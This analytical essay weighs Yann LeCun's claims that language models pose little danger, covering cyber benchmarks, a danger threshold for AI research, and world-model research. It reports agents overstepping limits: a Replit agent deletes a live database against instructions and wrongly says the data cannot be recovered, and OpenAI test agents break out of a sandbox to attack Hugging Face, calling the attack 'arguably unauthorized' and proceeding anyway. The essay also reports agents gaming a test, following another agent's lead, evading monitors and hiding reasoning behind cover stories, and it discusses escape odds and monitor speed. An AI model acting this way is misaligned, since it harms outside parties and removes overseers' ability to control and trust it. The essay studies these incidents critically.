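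The advance in exploits was real. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In one of the tests, a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of these scenarios, its successor Mythos 5 in 37%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 17%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, in none.

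Epoch was much less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of computing credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security company, claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos also found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software that people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

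*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast, with the clearest gains on simulated attacks that require many steps. Every other model had failed one of these simulations in all ten attempts, and Epoch notes that Mythos completed it in three out of ten. But Quinn, reporting for the technology site DIGIT, stressed that AISI could not tell whether the model could seriously threaten a well-defended system, because the simulated networks were vulnerable.

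Two days after the announcement, LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (reproduced by NewsX). He was responding to AISLE, which had argued that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis (Telecomlive, *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*).

This was partly right as a complaint about Anthropic, since Epoch later found only thin evidence for a leap in finding flaws. But it undermines the reply that language models are too weak to be dangerous. If small, cheap models can do much of what Mythos does, Mythos is less special, but the ability to attack computers is more widespread, and withholding one model won't contain it. LeCun's argument depends on language models in general being incapable of great harm, which is close to the opposite of saying that many of them can do this. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that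 Mythos was unique and thought it unclear how large the advance was, but he concluded in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the problem is far greater than one company and one model.

LeCun returned to the subject in June, after the United States had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. He compared the ban to suppressing the printing press, and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026)). The comparison works well for a chatbot that explains chemistry to students, but less well for an agent, which can carry out tasks that a book can only describe. He was reasonably worried that a few companies and governments would control a technology that everyone will depend on, but that is a separate question from how much damage the technology could do.

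Language models have so far done less harm than the alarm suggested. Epoch notes that the release of GPT-5.5, which is not so far behind Mythos, led to no catastrophe. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and criminals may be slow to adopt new methods or may find that older kinds of fraud are still profitable. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence that the world can absorb some dangerous capabilities, not that models lack them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without any criminals involved. Epoch expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch their software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

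### Biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but could no longer rule it out. Companies and AISI have since put a great deal of effort into blocking and testing dangerous biology questions. This suggests that they take the capability seriously, but it is only indirect evidence of how large the capability is.

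LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger for work with viruses than for hacking. Growing and handling a virus takes skills that people partly learn only by practice, and a model that answers exam questions better than a professor may still be a poor guide for a beginner whose cells keep dying. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which some beginners do harmless but comparable laboratory work with a model's help and others do it with only the internet. If the group with the model did far better, that would suggest a model can help people do dangerous work even if it can't do physical tasks itself.

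### From serious harm to extinction

The argument that language models are too weak to be dangerous is much stronger when applied to human extinction, the subject of LeCun's most confident statements. An attack ten times as bad as WannaCry would be a disaster, and people might die in hospitals without power, but humanity would survive. To kill everyone, a machine would have to reach people in submarines, in Antarctica and on remote islands. To keep operating afterwards, it would also need something to run the power stations, repair the cables and make new chips.

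Until robots can do ordinary physical work, any AI system depends on people to keep it running. It therefore has a reason to leave them alive, and they have a chance to switch it off. A system might persuade or pay people to do its work, but it would struggle to replace them all. So someone could reasonably accept every result about mathematics and hacking and still agree with LeCun that today's language models won't wipe out humanity.

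Many possible harms fall between a cancelled appointment and extinction. An event that killed a million people would spare more than 99.98% of humanity and still be among the worst in history. LeCun's reassurances tend to skip these intermediate harms, but his argument that language models are too weak to be dangerous has to cover them to justify calling the risk manageable.

### What a danger threshold would look like

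A useful threshold must be observable before the harm it warns of. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the likely cause is AI doing the research rather than something like more computing power. Faster progress isn't itself a harm, but it would leave people less time to prepare for whatever comes next, and LeCun relies on them having plenty of time.

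METR investigated the acceleration of AI R&D inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main result that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because the range includes values well below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

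A sensible threshold for hacking would be an agent that repeatedly takes over well-defended networks, without human help and against active defenders, at a price ordinary criminals could afford. AISI's tests of Mythos did not establish whether it can do this. For loss of control, the threshold might be an agent that can earn money, copy itself to new computers and keep running while its operators try to stop it. People can test for both in closed environments, provided the agents cannot escape.

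LeCun seems not to have named a threshold of his own. The closest he has come is telling Brown that language models can't truly plan. If finishing a week's work without help counts as planning, the best models can often do it. If only a system with a world model can "truly" plan, then no language model could qualify, even one that shut down hospitals. The claim that language models are too weak would then be true by definition and useless as reassurance.

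His other remarks don't supply a test either. He said in Seoul that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, but by the time anyone could observe AI doing so, it would be too late. A robot that clears the table would be a real achievement, but it would be little evidence of whether an agent can break into a bank. LeCun could make his position much easier to assess by saying which result on a network, in a laboratory or in an AI company would persuade him that a language model had become dangerous.

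## Accidents with AI agents and the defence that they are preventable

In 2026, LeCun repeatedly warned that agents built on language models are unsafe, however capable they are. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he said he could not imagine building such systems unless they could predict the consequences of their actions. The website Stellar Moments, summarising an interview he gave there, quotes him as calling agents based on language models "a recipe for disaster". He made the same argument at Brown University in April and on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* in May. According to the episode description in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he considers language models intrinsically unsafe.

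### Acting without foresight

If someone asks an agent to free up space on a company's server, the model reads the request and a list of folders, then writes a command, perhaps to delete the largest folder. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Nothing in this loop forces the model to predict what a command will do to the server, or to consider whether the company would want that. If the deleted folder held the only copy of the customer records, the first sign of the mistake may be a later error message.

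In the objective-driven design that LeCun proposes, the prediction would have to come before the choice.

Language models can make such predictions in words, though. Most good models will answer correctly if asked what happens when someone deletes a folder with no backup, and models that reason before acting often write down such predictions unprompted. So it's too strong to say they cannot foresee consequences, at least for software, where manuals describe what most commands do. But nothing guarantees that a model will make a prediction before it acts, or that it will act on the prediction if it does.

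Jason Lemkin, a software investor, ran into this problem in July 2025 while building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, along with records on more than 1,200 business executives. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had made a catastrophic error of judgment. The underlying model could evidently work out why the deletion was bad, but it hadn't used that knowledge in time. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back.

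An accident like this takes very little intelligence, since the agent needed only a password, permission to delete things, and one mistake. LeCun's argument about foresight therefore implies that a system can be dangerous because it is incompetent and has access to something valuable. The damage depends mostly on what people have connected the system to, so a mistake that ruins a hobby project in one place could wipe a hospital's appointment system in another.

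Such accidents are in tension with LeCun's claim that language models are too weak to be a threat, because weaker models are more likely to cause them. More capable agents should make fewer mistakes like the one that affected Lemkin, but people will also trust them with more, so the total damage could rise or fall.

Lemkin's case still supports learning by trial and error. He noticed the fault quickly, the damage was to his own project, and he restored the data. Replit then began automatically separating its customers' test databases from their live ones, a standard precaution in software engineering. If every accident with an agent went like this, LeCun would be right to be relaxed about them.

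### LeCun's response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). This was the most serious of the incidents LeCun had "zero concerns" about. He blamed the sandboxes and poor human oversight, and told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly held OpenAI's management responsible.

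OpenAI's first statement partly supports LeCun's description of the agents. The company was testing the models' hacking ability, and OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They broke into Hugging Face to cheat by looking for the answers, not out of hostility towards anyone. OpenAI had also left off some of the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

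But nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and some of them noted this in their reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but served the goal. A second agent held back because the task didn't cover real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Several others declined to take part.

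LeCun's theory about foresight explains this badly. These agents could tell that they were about to intrude on an outside company, and that didn't stop them. (They did lack foresight in other ways. Most already had the answer they needed, but they kept going for days because they wrongly expected the marking software to reject it.)

If the agents really did what they were asked, then somebody had asked for the wrong thing. Russell made this point in 2019 with the example of a robot that fetches coffee, and LeCun replied that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent such behaviour. OpenAI's investigation suggests that preventing it is harder. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. OpenAI sometimes rewarded this by mistake, although it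 had invested heavily in catching this kind of cheating.

The test itself also contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and some may have no known solution. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, whereas a person would eventually have stopped. The longer the agents worked on a task they could not solve, the more risks some of them took. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

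### Control of the model and control of its surroundings

LeCun's verdict on the sandboxes follows from his view that language models cannot be controlled, since laboratories must then contain them. But by the same reasoning, containment at other laboratories matters too, and Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both said after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. It is hard to see how LeCun can have "zero concerns" when he has such a low opinion of both the models and the laboratories' security.

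A little arithmetic shows why the sandbox matters more if the model is hard to control. Let a be the chance that an agent tries to escape during a test run, and c the chance that an attempt gets past the sandbox and the people watching it. The chance of an escape is then

P(escape) = a × c.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower. In 300,000 runs like those in the tests, the model would be expected to make 4,500 attempts. If the sandbox stopped all but 1 attempt in 10,000, the expected number of escapes would be about 0.45.

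To make escapes a hundred times rarer, the company can reduce either a or c by a factor of 100. If LeCun is right that training cannot make the model much safer, the whole improvement has to come from the sandbox, which can then fail no more than once in a million attempts. His pessimism about language models is therefore a reason to worry more about sandbox failures.

The multiplication is also too optimistic, because attempts aren't independent. Once one agent finds a hole, c is close to 1 for every agent that knows about it, until somebody closes it. In July the agents passed their discoveries to one another. METR's independent review found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If each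 of 1,200 agents independently had a 99% chance of declining to look for a way out, the chance that all of them declined would be about 1 in 170,000. The refusals OpenAI quotes are encouraging evidence that training had some effect, but they could not have protected anyone by themselves.

Developers do seem able to reduce a. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. Some of that improvement comes from telling the model how to behave, so LeCun's division between an uncontrollable model and a controllable cage is too sharp. (It also makes the incident look more preventable, since OpenAI already had these protections and hadn't used them in the test.)

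### Was it "totally preventable"?

The best evidence for LeCun's verdict is that preventing the break-in would not have required any new technology. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning during much of its training and most of its internal programming work, but not during these tests. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because the company had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Still, it is hard to conclude from the account that the break-in was inevitable.

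"Horribly designed" is harsher than the evidence supports. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Designers can't fix flaws they don't know about, but they can assume such flaws exist and add further barriers, as OpenAI has since done.

A preventable accident can still be likely to happen again. Investigators find that most plane crashes were preventable, yet aviation authorities are extremely concerned about them. Prevention also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to save that money by not monitoring a test that looks harmless.

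### How well did trial and error work?

If LeCun is right that AI safety is an engineering problem, faults like this one will occur, and people will find and repair them. The aftermath is therefore a better test of his view than the break-in itself. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except for the date of the June alert, which comes from Sabin's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
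|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages without permission, and some forbidden use of the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes its repair, and agents regain access to the internet |
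| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models |

People at OpenAI saw the first signs about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages another team had noticed in May, so they repaired the damaged system without realising that agents were cooperating through it, and the repair held for less than a day. Noticing a fault is evidently not enough if the people repairing it don't know what others have noticed.

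Hugging Face's security staff, with help from their own AI agents, detected the intruders and stopped them before OpenAI got in touch. This supports LeCun's expectation that defenders will have powerful AI too. But Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise in AI, and a school or a small hospital might not have noticed the intrusion.

Hugging Face, a bystander, also bore much of the harm. Sabin reported that the agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and used accounts on other services. OpenAI was also harmed, including by access to hundreds of stored passwords and keys, but said its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk, as a test pilot does when an aircraft maker tests a new design.

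The timing is a further difficulty for LeCun, who expects engineers to fix a prototype's problems before they release it widely. The damage in July came mainly from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it happened at the stage that is supposed to make later stages safe. LeCun's answer to the alignment problem was trial and error in sandboxed systems, so a sandbox that fails to contain a system is a problem for his method as well as for OpenAI's.

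OpenAI made substantial changes in response. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and isolated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. It now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. That rule would have applied to a case like the June alert, which staff looked at and let pass.

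OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. LeCun's explanation in October was close to OpenAI's original one. The difference matters in practice because better security doesn't remove a tendency to cheat that a model has learned in training.

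In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents. It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Ten days later, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of questionable behaviour. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. The company again paused training on its most capable models.

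That number sounds worse than it is because it includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the episodes aren't known to have harmed anyone. Even a low rate produces many episodes over hundreds of thousands of test runs. The disclosures also don't prove that the August repairs failed, since many of the episodes may have happened earlier. A company that looks harder for faults will find more of them, which is how trial and error should work.

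Some people at OpenAI told Mills that the Hugging Face incident was a one-off, and security researchers agreed that simple fixes would prevent parts of it. Other executives and researchers had little confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because they would have to anticipate every route an agent might take, even those no human had thought of. This resembles LeCun's own objection to fine-tuning, since the routes to forbid also have a long tail of rare cases.

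### Would the same repairs work on a stronger system?

Several things that helped OpenAI in July, including the agents' clumsiness, may not help with a more capable model. The agents got in the way of one another's work and overloaded one of OpenAI's own systems, causing the outage that brought in the security team. Better planners might have avoided the outage and attracted less attention. So foresight, which LeCun says agents lack, would have prevented Lemkin's accident but might have made this one harder to detect.

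The speed of the response also matters. About three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour is much shorter than three days, but it would be too slow against a system that needed only 40 minutes to break in. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

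The agents also wrote down what they were doing. One celebrated a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH" in its reasoning, and many openly discussed whether they were allowed to continue. A monitor that reads such text is useful only as long as the text reflects what the agent is doing.

That may already be changing, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 24 November. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest models. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed,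 while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

Anonymous sources can't show how many employees hold these views, and outsiders can't inspect the tests. LeCun would probably discount the report further. In October he had told Forlini that people working on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and that followers of effective altruism in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Fear can spread through a workplace, but OpenAI's records of the July break-in, the independent review and Hugging Face's detection don't depend on anyone's beliefs about AI. They make it plausible that the staff are describing a real problem, though not that it is as bad as the most frightened of them believe.

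Neither company denied in its reply to Mills that there was a problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but LeCun's criticism of the sandboxes suggests why it might not be enough. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the Hugging Face attack came from a model that was already being kept internal.

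## Whether the dangerous systems will still be language models

LeCun's reassurance holds only if AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous will be designed differently from today's language models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to be a counterexample, since they ran on language models and operated for days. But they may not be language models in LeCun's sense, because he uses the term more narrowly than most people do.

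### What LeCun calls a "pure LLM"

In his conversation with Manyika in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun said, "There's no search in a pure LLM." Search here means looking through many possible solutions for a good one. It needs one component to propose solutions and another to check them.

In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a program on this principle and called it the General Problem Solver. They had not realised how quickly the possibilities multiply. A salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, too many to check one by one. Later programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, use one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to evaluate them, so they can skip most of the possibilities.

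A pure LLM does none of this and simply writes its answer token by token. LeCun said that some systems have a language model write many candidates and a separate network choose the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". He doesn't think much of them, though, and called their search "very primitive". He wants machines to search among abstract representations instead of strings of words, as he believes people do. (Someone getting a sofa through a doorway pictures turning it, and doesn't draft ten paragraphs about sofas and pick the best one.)

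### How present systems differ from text predictors

A reasoning model starts out as a text predictor. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying text to copy. Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem 64 times and a program finds that 4 of the answers are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.0625. One common method makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, weighting each attempt by its distance from the average, which is 0.9375 for a success and 0.0625 for a failure. After many thousands of problems, the model writes in whatever way tends to produce right answers, even if no person would write like that.

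This training encourages the model to reason at length before it answers. It can try one approach, notice a contradiction and go back. With tools, it can also write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the mistake.

A system that writes a hundred proofs and submits them all to a proof checker clearly isn't a pure LLM. It's harder to classify a model that writes one long piece of reasoning. No separate network chooses between candidates, but the text may contain several attempts and the model's reasons for abandoning them. An agent that keeps repairing a program until it works is also searching, and it checks each version by running it. On a strict reading of LeCun's definition, few of the systems that alarmed people in 2026 were pure LLMs.

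### Why the definition doesn't rescue the argument

If reasoning models and agents count as LLMs, it is hard to keep calling LLMs weak, because these systems have proved famous conjectures and can often finish a week's work.

If systems that add to an LLM don't count as LLMs, LeCun's prediction about pure LLMs may well be right. He said on the Big Technology Podcast that AI won't reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs", which doesn't rule out reaching it with the help of nearly everything developers have added. Some evidence supports him, since models can do far longer sums when they write out their reasoning.

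But this defence removes the reassurance, because developers have moved away from the pure LLM without adopting the design LeCun recommends. Their systems' behaviour still comes from training, and they have no built-in guardrails. The checkers don't provide any, because a proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether it is harmful, and a program that tests whether a cyberattack has succeeded will reward successful attacks. So LeCun's objection that training can't cover the long tail of prompts applies to these systems as much as to a pure LLM.

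Reinforcement learning, which makes these systems more than text predictors, has also made some of them harder to control. A model rewarded for success may learn to cheat, as some of OpenAI's agents had before the Hugging Face attack.

LeCun could then be right that powerful systems will have a different design from language models, but he would have no grounds for saying that people will be able to control them. His argument for control is about objective-driven AI, and these systems would not be objective-driven AI.

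### The best reply open to LeCun

LeCun could answer that present systems are strong only in unusual subjects. According to a summary of his May 2026 interview, *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he thinks language models do well in fields such as mathematics, where the reasoning is done in language itself. Computers can also often check results in these fields, but nobody has a program that checks whether a plan for running a company or taking over a country will work.

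Without a good checker, searching through text soon becomes infeasible. An agent with 10 plausible actions at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10^20 possible twenty-step plans. It can't try them all in the real world, so it needs a way to predict which ones will work. LeCun could therefore argue that today's hybrids will stall before they can threaten humanity, and that anything stronger will need a world model. He told Manyika that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

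This position is coherent and fits the evidence that agents do worse at messy office work than at self-contained tests. It is most convincing about human extinction and much less convincing about hacking, where an attacker immediately gets the feedback that search needs.

LeCun could also point out that a system that chooses between candidate plans has a natural place for a safety check, because its developers could reject any plan that a second network classifies as harmful, however well it scores. That would be an improvement, but the second network would also have to be trained on examples, and someone would have to install it. Companies can already add a similar check to language models, so this isn't a reason to expect the design of AI systems to change before they become dangerous.

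### LeCun's forecasts and AMI Labs

LeCun gave dates for his expectations in an Unsupervised Learning interview, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, published on 15 May 2026. According to the interview's description, which French Tech Journal reproduces, he predicts that the industry will recognise the "paradigm shift" by early 2027. According to the summary of the interview, he also expects a general method for training layered world models on many kinds of data within a year. The summary also mentions demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months, or between May and November 2027.

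As of early December 2026, the first of these forecasts has only a few months left. "Recognise" is a vague word, and on a generous reading the prediction has partly come true. In May, Fortune (2026) described growing momentum behind world models and a continuing shift in how researchers think about intelligence. A month later, another article in Fortune (2026) reported that venture capitalists were backing companies that apply world models to video games and weather prediction, though the near-term uses of world models were less apparent than those of AI coding tools. But the leading companies' strongest products still run on language models, and investing in world models doesn't mean abandoning that approach. A stricter test would be whether any of those companies builds its main product on something other than a language model.

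AMI Labs has plenty of money to try. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)). The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Their backing shows that some well-informed people think LeCun may be right, but investors in young companies expect most of their investments to fail.

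In August the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that LeCun had indicated AMI might have no product for about five years. It ranked AMI last on every measure in a comparison of new AI companies founded by researchers from the big laboratories, though the analyst admitted this might be mainly "because I believe in LLMs and LeCun does not".

The length of task that agents can complete has lately doubled every few months. Even if it doubled only once a year from now on, agents that can now finish a week's work would be able to finish 32 weeks' work in five years, by the time AMI had something to sell. The trend may break, but LeCun's argument holds only if it breaks soon.

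A financial crash is one thing that could keep future dangerous systems from being language models. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun told CNBC in June that AI laboratories face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices. It also notes that he was selling the alternative. A crash would slow the training of larger language models, but it would not remove the existing ones, and AMI might also find it harder to raise another billion.

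### What world models can do

LeCun's preferred kind of world model is JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture. One neural network turns camera images into abstract summaries, and another predicts the next summary. He compared this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without tracking the position of each molecule. A JEPA model of a street could likewise predict where a car will go without predicting how each leaf on the trees will move.

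*V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, tested this approach on robot arms. The researchers first trained a model on internet video, then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict the effects of a robot's actions. To give the robot a task, they showed it a picture of the desired result. The system predicted the outcomes of 800 possible actions, kept the actions whose outcomes looked most like the picture, and repeated this ten times with refined guesses. The robot then carried out one action, looked again and made a new plan. The system took 16 seconds to choose each action.

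The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and each did ten trials of each task. They reached a given position in every trial. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. An older system that learned to imitate people grasped the cup in 15% of trials and never grasped the box. However, the researchers had supplied intermediate pictures for the moving task, and had tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

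*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 2.9 million recordings of 12 kinds of robot. The paper also tested π0.5, a robot controller that takes instructions in words.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, June 2025 | RoboJEPA, October 2026 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% | 5% |
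| Lift it | not tested | 50% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% (cup), 65% (box), with intermediate pictures | 27%, with only a final picture | 53% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the set-ups differ and π0.5 had extra training on data from this type of robot. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in those data. The results are still encouraging for LeCun, because the same planning method worked on all three tasks and larger models generally did better. However, these tasks are much simpler than clearing a dinner table.

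World models also accumulate errors, the problem that LeCun sees in language models. To plan several steps ahead, they feed their predictions back in as inputs, so they too are autoregressive. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another paper that LeCun co-wrote, acknowledges that errors accumulate as the plan gets longer. Its remedy is to carry out only the first few actions and then make a new plan from a fresh image. Zholus and colleagues found that training a model on longer chains of its own predictions also helps. With chains of ten steps instead of two, the larger models learned to move a simulated arm around an obstacle, while small ones tended to get stuck behind it. Language models can recover from errors in similar ways, by reading an error message or training on their own output. If world models can work despite accumulating errors, those errors alone don't show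 that language models will fail.

Data may be a more serious obstacle. Zholus and colleagues fitted prediction error to the formula

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the amount of computing used in training and E is the error that would remain however much computing they added. A, α and γ are constants estimated from the data. The formula, fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, predicted the errors of the larger ones well. It also indicated that the largest models were already close to E. The researchers concluded that further progress will probably require more, and more varied, recordings of robots, and not just bigger models. Language models could start from the text of the internet, but somebody has to collect most robot data with a robot.

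Better designs may reduce the need for data. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) combined a representation organised around objects with a new predictor, and its model succeeded in 86.1% of trials on a robot-arm benchmark, compared with 35.2% for a recent version of V-JEPA. But a model that does well on familiar scenes can do much worse when the scenes change. *La-JEPA* (2026) reached 95.2% on 20 simulated tasks when the scenes were clean, and 56.5% when the researchers varied them at random.

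Over the same period, agents built on language models improved faster at work that matters for safety. OpenAI's agents, for example, doubled their success rate on research tasks of a few hours between March and October 2026. The tests are too different for their percentages to show which approach is better, and LeCun may yet be proved right about robots. But the systems that can already attack a company's computers descend from language models, and robots controlled by the best world models still drop objects.

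The two approaches may also merge before either replaces the other. One of the systems that *La-JEPA* outperformed combined a JEPA world model with the language model Qwen2.5. A more capable system of this kind might use a language model to interpret requests and propose goals, and a world model to work out how to achieve them. It would have the foresight that LeCun says language models lack, but its goals would still come from a language model, which he considers uncontrollable.

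## Whether objective-driven AI would be safe by design

In the system LeCun proposes, people write the goals and safety rules, and the machine checks every plan against them before it acts. A hybrid that took its goals from a language model would be a different system. Nobody has built LeCun's design at near human level, but it is specific enough to examine, and researchers have begun testing small versions.

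### The design as an algorithm

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink and a child is standing in the way. An objective-driven system would choose its movements as follows.

1. A perception network turns the camera image into a set of numbers, s₀, that represents the present state of the kitchen.
2. The system proposes a series of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action, so that sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
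4. A task cost T measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal, and a guardrail cost G measures the harm in each predicted state.
5. The system searches for the series of actions with the lowest total.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and repeats the process.

For a plan of n actions, the total is

total cost = T(sₙ) + w × (G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)),

where w is the weight on harm. With several guardrails, each has its own cost and weight. The sum runs over the whole path because a plan can end well and still do damage on the way. (The knife reaches the sink, but the child has a cut arm.)

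In his Harvard slides, LeCun says this approach is identical to model predictive control, which engineers have used for decades to run oil refineries. Refinery engineers usually fit a fairly simple model to measurements from the plant and set the limits by hand, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn a much richer world model from video and other data. For long tasks, he proposes planning at several levels, with guardrails at every level. In his example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high-level plan includes getting to the airport, and a lower-level plan includes going down to the street and finding a taxi.

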